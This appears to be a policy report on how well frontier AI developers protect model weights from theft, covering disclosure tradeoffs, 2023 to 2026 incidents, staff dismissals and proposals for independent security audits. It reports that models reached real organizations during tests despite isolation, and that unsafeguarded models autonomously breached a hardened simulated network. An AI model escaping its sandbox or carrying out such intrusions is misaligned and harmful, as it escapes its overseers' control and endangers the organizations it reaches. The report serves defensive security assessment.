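| Information | What an attacker could do with it | What outsiders would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in scope | Use a method the company has excluded | A promise to hold the company to |
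| RAND level claimed, with a date | Little | A way to compare companies |
| Outcome of an audit or simulated attack | Exploit any weakness still open | Evidence that doesn't come only from the company |
| Number of people with access | Estimate how many people it could recruit | A measure of the insider risk |
| Alarm thresholds | Stay just below them | Almost nothing |
| Names of approvers | Choose whom to bribe | Almost nothing |

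Outsiders could learn a lot from the first four without learning how the company has configured its systems. RAND intended its levels partly as a shared language for developers and policymakers. Each level describes a result, so a company can state its level without describing its specific defenses.

Publishing even these details carries some risk. When Anthropic said its ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders, it showed foreign intelligence services a limit of its protection, but they would already have known that recruiting a researcher is a good way to steal a model. Audit results are more sensitive, and a company could fix the weaknesses before disclosing them, as software makers usually try to do. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators see the full audit.

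### What past incidents show about weight theft

Break-ins and leaks are evidence that doesn't depend on how a company words its policies. But they are a poor way to compare companies, because one with good monitoring will find more intrusions and a candid one will report more of them.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not got into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The incident therefore provides no direct evidence about weight theft. It is more relevant to algorithmic secrets, which staff discuss in forums like this one. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people and careless processes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

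Anthropic had three lapses within about two months in 2026, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*:

- In March, a misconfigured content system revealed information about its Claude Mythos Preview model earlier than the company intended. A system for publishing web pages has little to do with where a company stores its weights.
- Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That was a serious mistake in handling code, but the code doesn't contain the model.
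- In April, an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview itself, using access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. It happened on the day Anthropic released the model to a limited set of organizations.

The April breach is the most relevant because a contractor with legitimate access is an insider, and Anthropic requires partners that host its models to control access. But people can use a model without having its weights, and the essay does not report that anyone copied them. The breach suggests that Anthropic's control over who could use the model was weak in at least one place, but it does not show whether the bandwidth caps and two-party control around the weights would have held.

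The essay treats the lapses as evidence of a "low baseline security posture" at Anthropic and considers them more worrying than OpenAI's 2023 breach, even though Anthropic had published a far clearer list of the attackers it planned to stop. The essay also puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 without explaining why. It found some evidence that OpenAI was taking steps toward SL4 similar to Anthropic's, though OpenAI had published less detail about them. The essay sensibly did not treat the missing detail as proof that OpenAI was doing less.

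Other disclosures concern what models did. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack other organizations. The group used Anthropic's service and didn't need to steal the model, so the campaign isn't evidence of how well the weights are protected. In 2026, according to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organizations during tests. Like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, these cases show that isolation failed or was incomplete. Someone stealing weights might use the same gap, but would also have to move a terabyte or more of data through it.

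Neither company appears to have published the result of a direct test in which outsiders with a researcher's login try to take the weights. The reviews that the *Financial Times* covered in December 2026 don't provide such a test for Anthropic if, as reported, RAND worked without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

### What news reports add about OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider risk team, whose job includes keeping model weights from leaving the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals to The Information and explained that it faced a wider set of threats as it grew. The report doesn't establish whether OpenAI replaced them or whether the remaining team was stronger or weaker, so the dismissals could have been a cut or a reorganization. OpenAI described a dedicated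 insider-risk program in August 2025, so it had not abandoned the work. The dismissals are not evidence that anyone took weights.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, another report from that year, suggests that OpenAI was tightening its controls. Drawing on the *Financial Times*, it described biometric checks, stricter entry rules at data centers and internal systems that stayed offline unless someone approved a connection. Employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, for example, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a particular incident.

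If the report is accurate, it is good evidence that OpenAI's practices were stricter than its documents described. In 2024, OpenAI had written only that it was "pursuing" more segmentation of information, and it did not mention biometrics or who could discuss a project. Keeping systems offline would also make it harder for an employee to send weights out. But how much harder depends on how often OpenAI approved exceptions, and by July 2026 some of its research jobs could reach the internet.

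### The three dismissed researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that early accounts suggested some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI and the researchers describe the dismissals very differently. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

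Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. The researchers' letter stated that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

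Neither account mentions model weights. The dispute shows that OpenAI investigates and dismisses employees over how they handle information, which might deter some thieves. But outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule without seeing the rule and what the researchers shared.

The dispute matters more for outside assessment, because evaluators depend on employees who can explain how the company works in practice. The three feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. In November, OpenAI named METR among the groups it would allow to work on-site, so that relationship had continued.

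### Why a RAND level may mean less as attacks get cheaper

RAND defined its classes of attacker in 2024 by people, time, money and starting position. Until recently, an attacker with a small budget also had little skilled labor, but an AI model that can hack by itself may let someone with a few hundred dollars do what once took a team.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested AI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, which also tests OpenAI's systems by attacking them, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The defenses included dedicated computers for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Unlike AISI's earlier network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted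 way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research division's main administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

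RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, has up to $1,000 and several days. On cost alone, an amateur with $1,000 could pay for five runs at the median cost, and an OC3 criminal group could pay for nearly 6,000 with its $1 million.

The test does not show that amateurs can now steal model weights. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer who asked the public version to do this should face refusals. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching it, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defenses for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models' task ended once they had the password, but a thief would still have to move the weights past any bandwidth cap without being noticed.

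The router error let the models reach internal services from the start, roughly as an employee can, which makes the result more relevant to insider threats. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers basic insiders, such as a sales employee without hacking skills. Such an employee was once unlikely to get from an ordinary account to the systems that process weights, but might have a much better chance with a capable model and no safeguards.

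AISI's results have also changed quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can do reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

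Anthropic studied people who used AI for real cyber operations and rated 33 percent of them as medium risk or higher in the first half of the study period and 56 percent in the second half. Three security specialists quoted by CyberScoop concluded that "capabilities that previously required nation-state resources are now becoming broadly accessible". In a draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judged that AI currently favors attackers, despite some progress in using it to secure software.

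In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. States also benefit from AI. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that computing power improves performance on complex hacking tasks, which gives an advantage to attackers who can afford more of it. The gap between criminal gangs and intelligence services may therefore persist while both become more dangerous.

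RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, so the levels can stay valid as attackers improve. Its lists of measures are more likely to become outdated, because RAND's experts chose them for the attackers of 2024. A company that reached SL3 that year and changed nothing afterwards could have fallen below it by the end of 2026. Any claim to be at SL3 should therefore give a date and preferably say which AI models the company assumed its attackers would have.

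### Proposals for independent assessment

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, including claims about theft of model weights, using deep access to non-public information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more internal information and looks at the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

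RAND levels measure how secure a company is, while assurance levels measure how well its claims have been checked. A company could claim SL4 with almost no outside assurance, or have an excellent audit showing that it is only at SL2. A claim that combined the two, such as SL3 confirmed at AAL-2 on a particular date, would be much more useful than anything either company has published.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses if an assumption fails. For instance, if an auditor had assumed that amateurs could not break into a hardened network, the Zero Energy result would be a reason to re-examine the finding. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audits include active attacks, because a checklist can miss small weaknesses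 that an attacker could combine.

Auditors' financial dependence on their clients is a serious obstacle to independent audits. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients, and an auditor of frontier AI developers would have very few. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that researchers explore ways to pay auditors other than through the company under audit, and that policymakers create a body to oversee auditors.

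Several groups are working on parts of this:

- Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It helps to set audit standards but does not perform audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.
- The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, has described "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders check whether a developer's own conclusions have good support. For weight security, that could expose a poor argument, but it would be weaker than trying to steal a model.
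- RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, has studied how to give outside evaluators access to closed models securely. An evaluator with deep access is also a new insider, so better assessment can create some of the risk it is meant to measure.

Auditors also need a testable definition of each RAND level. RAND's work on an SL3 standard is more urgent for OpenAI and Anthropic than the SL5 standard that Thiergart's group has published, because the latest reviews placed both companies close to SL3.
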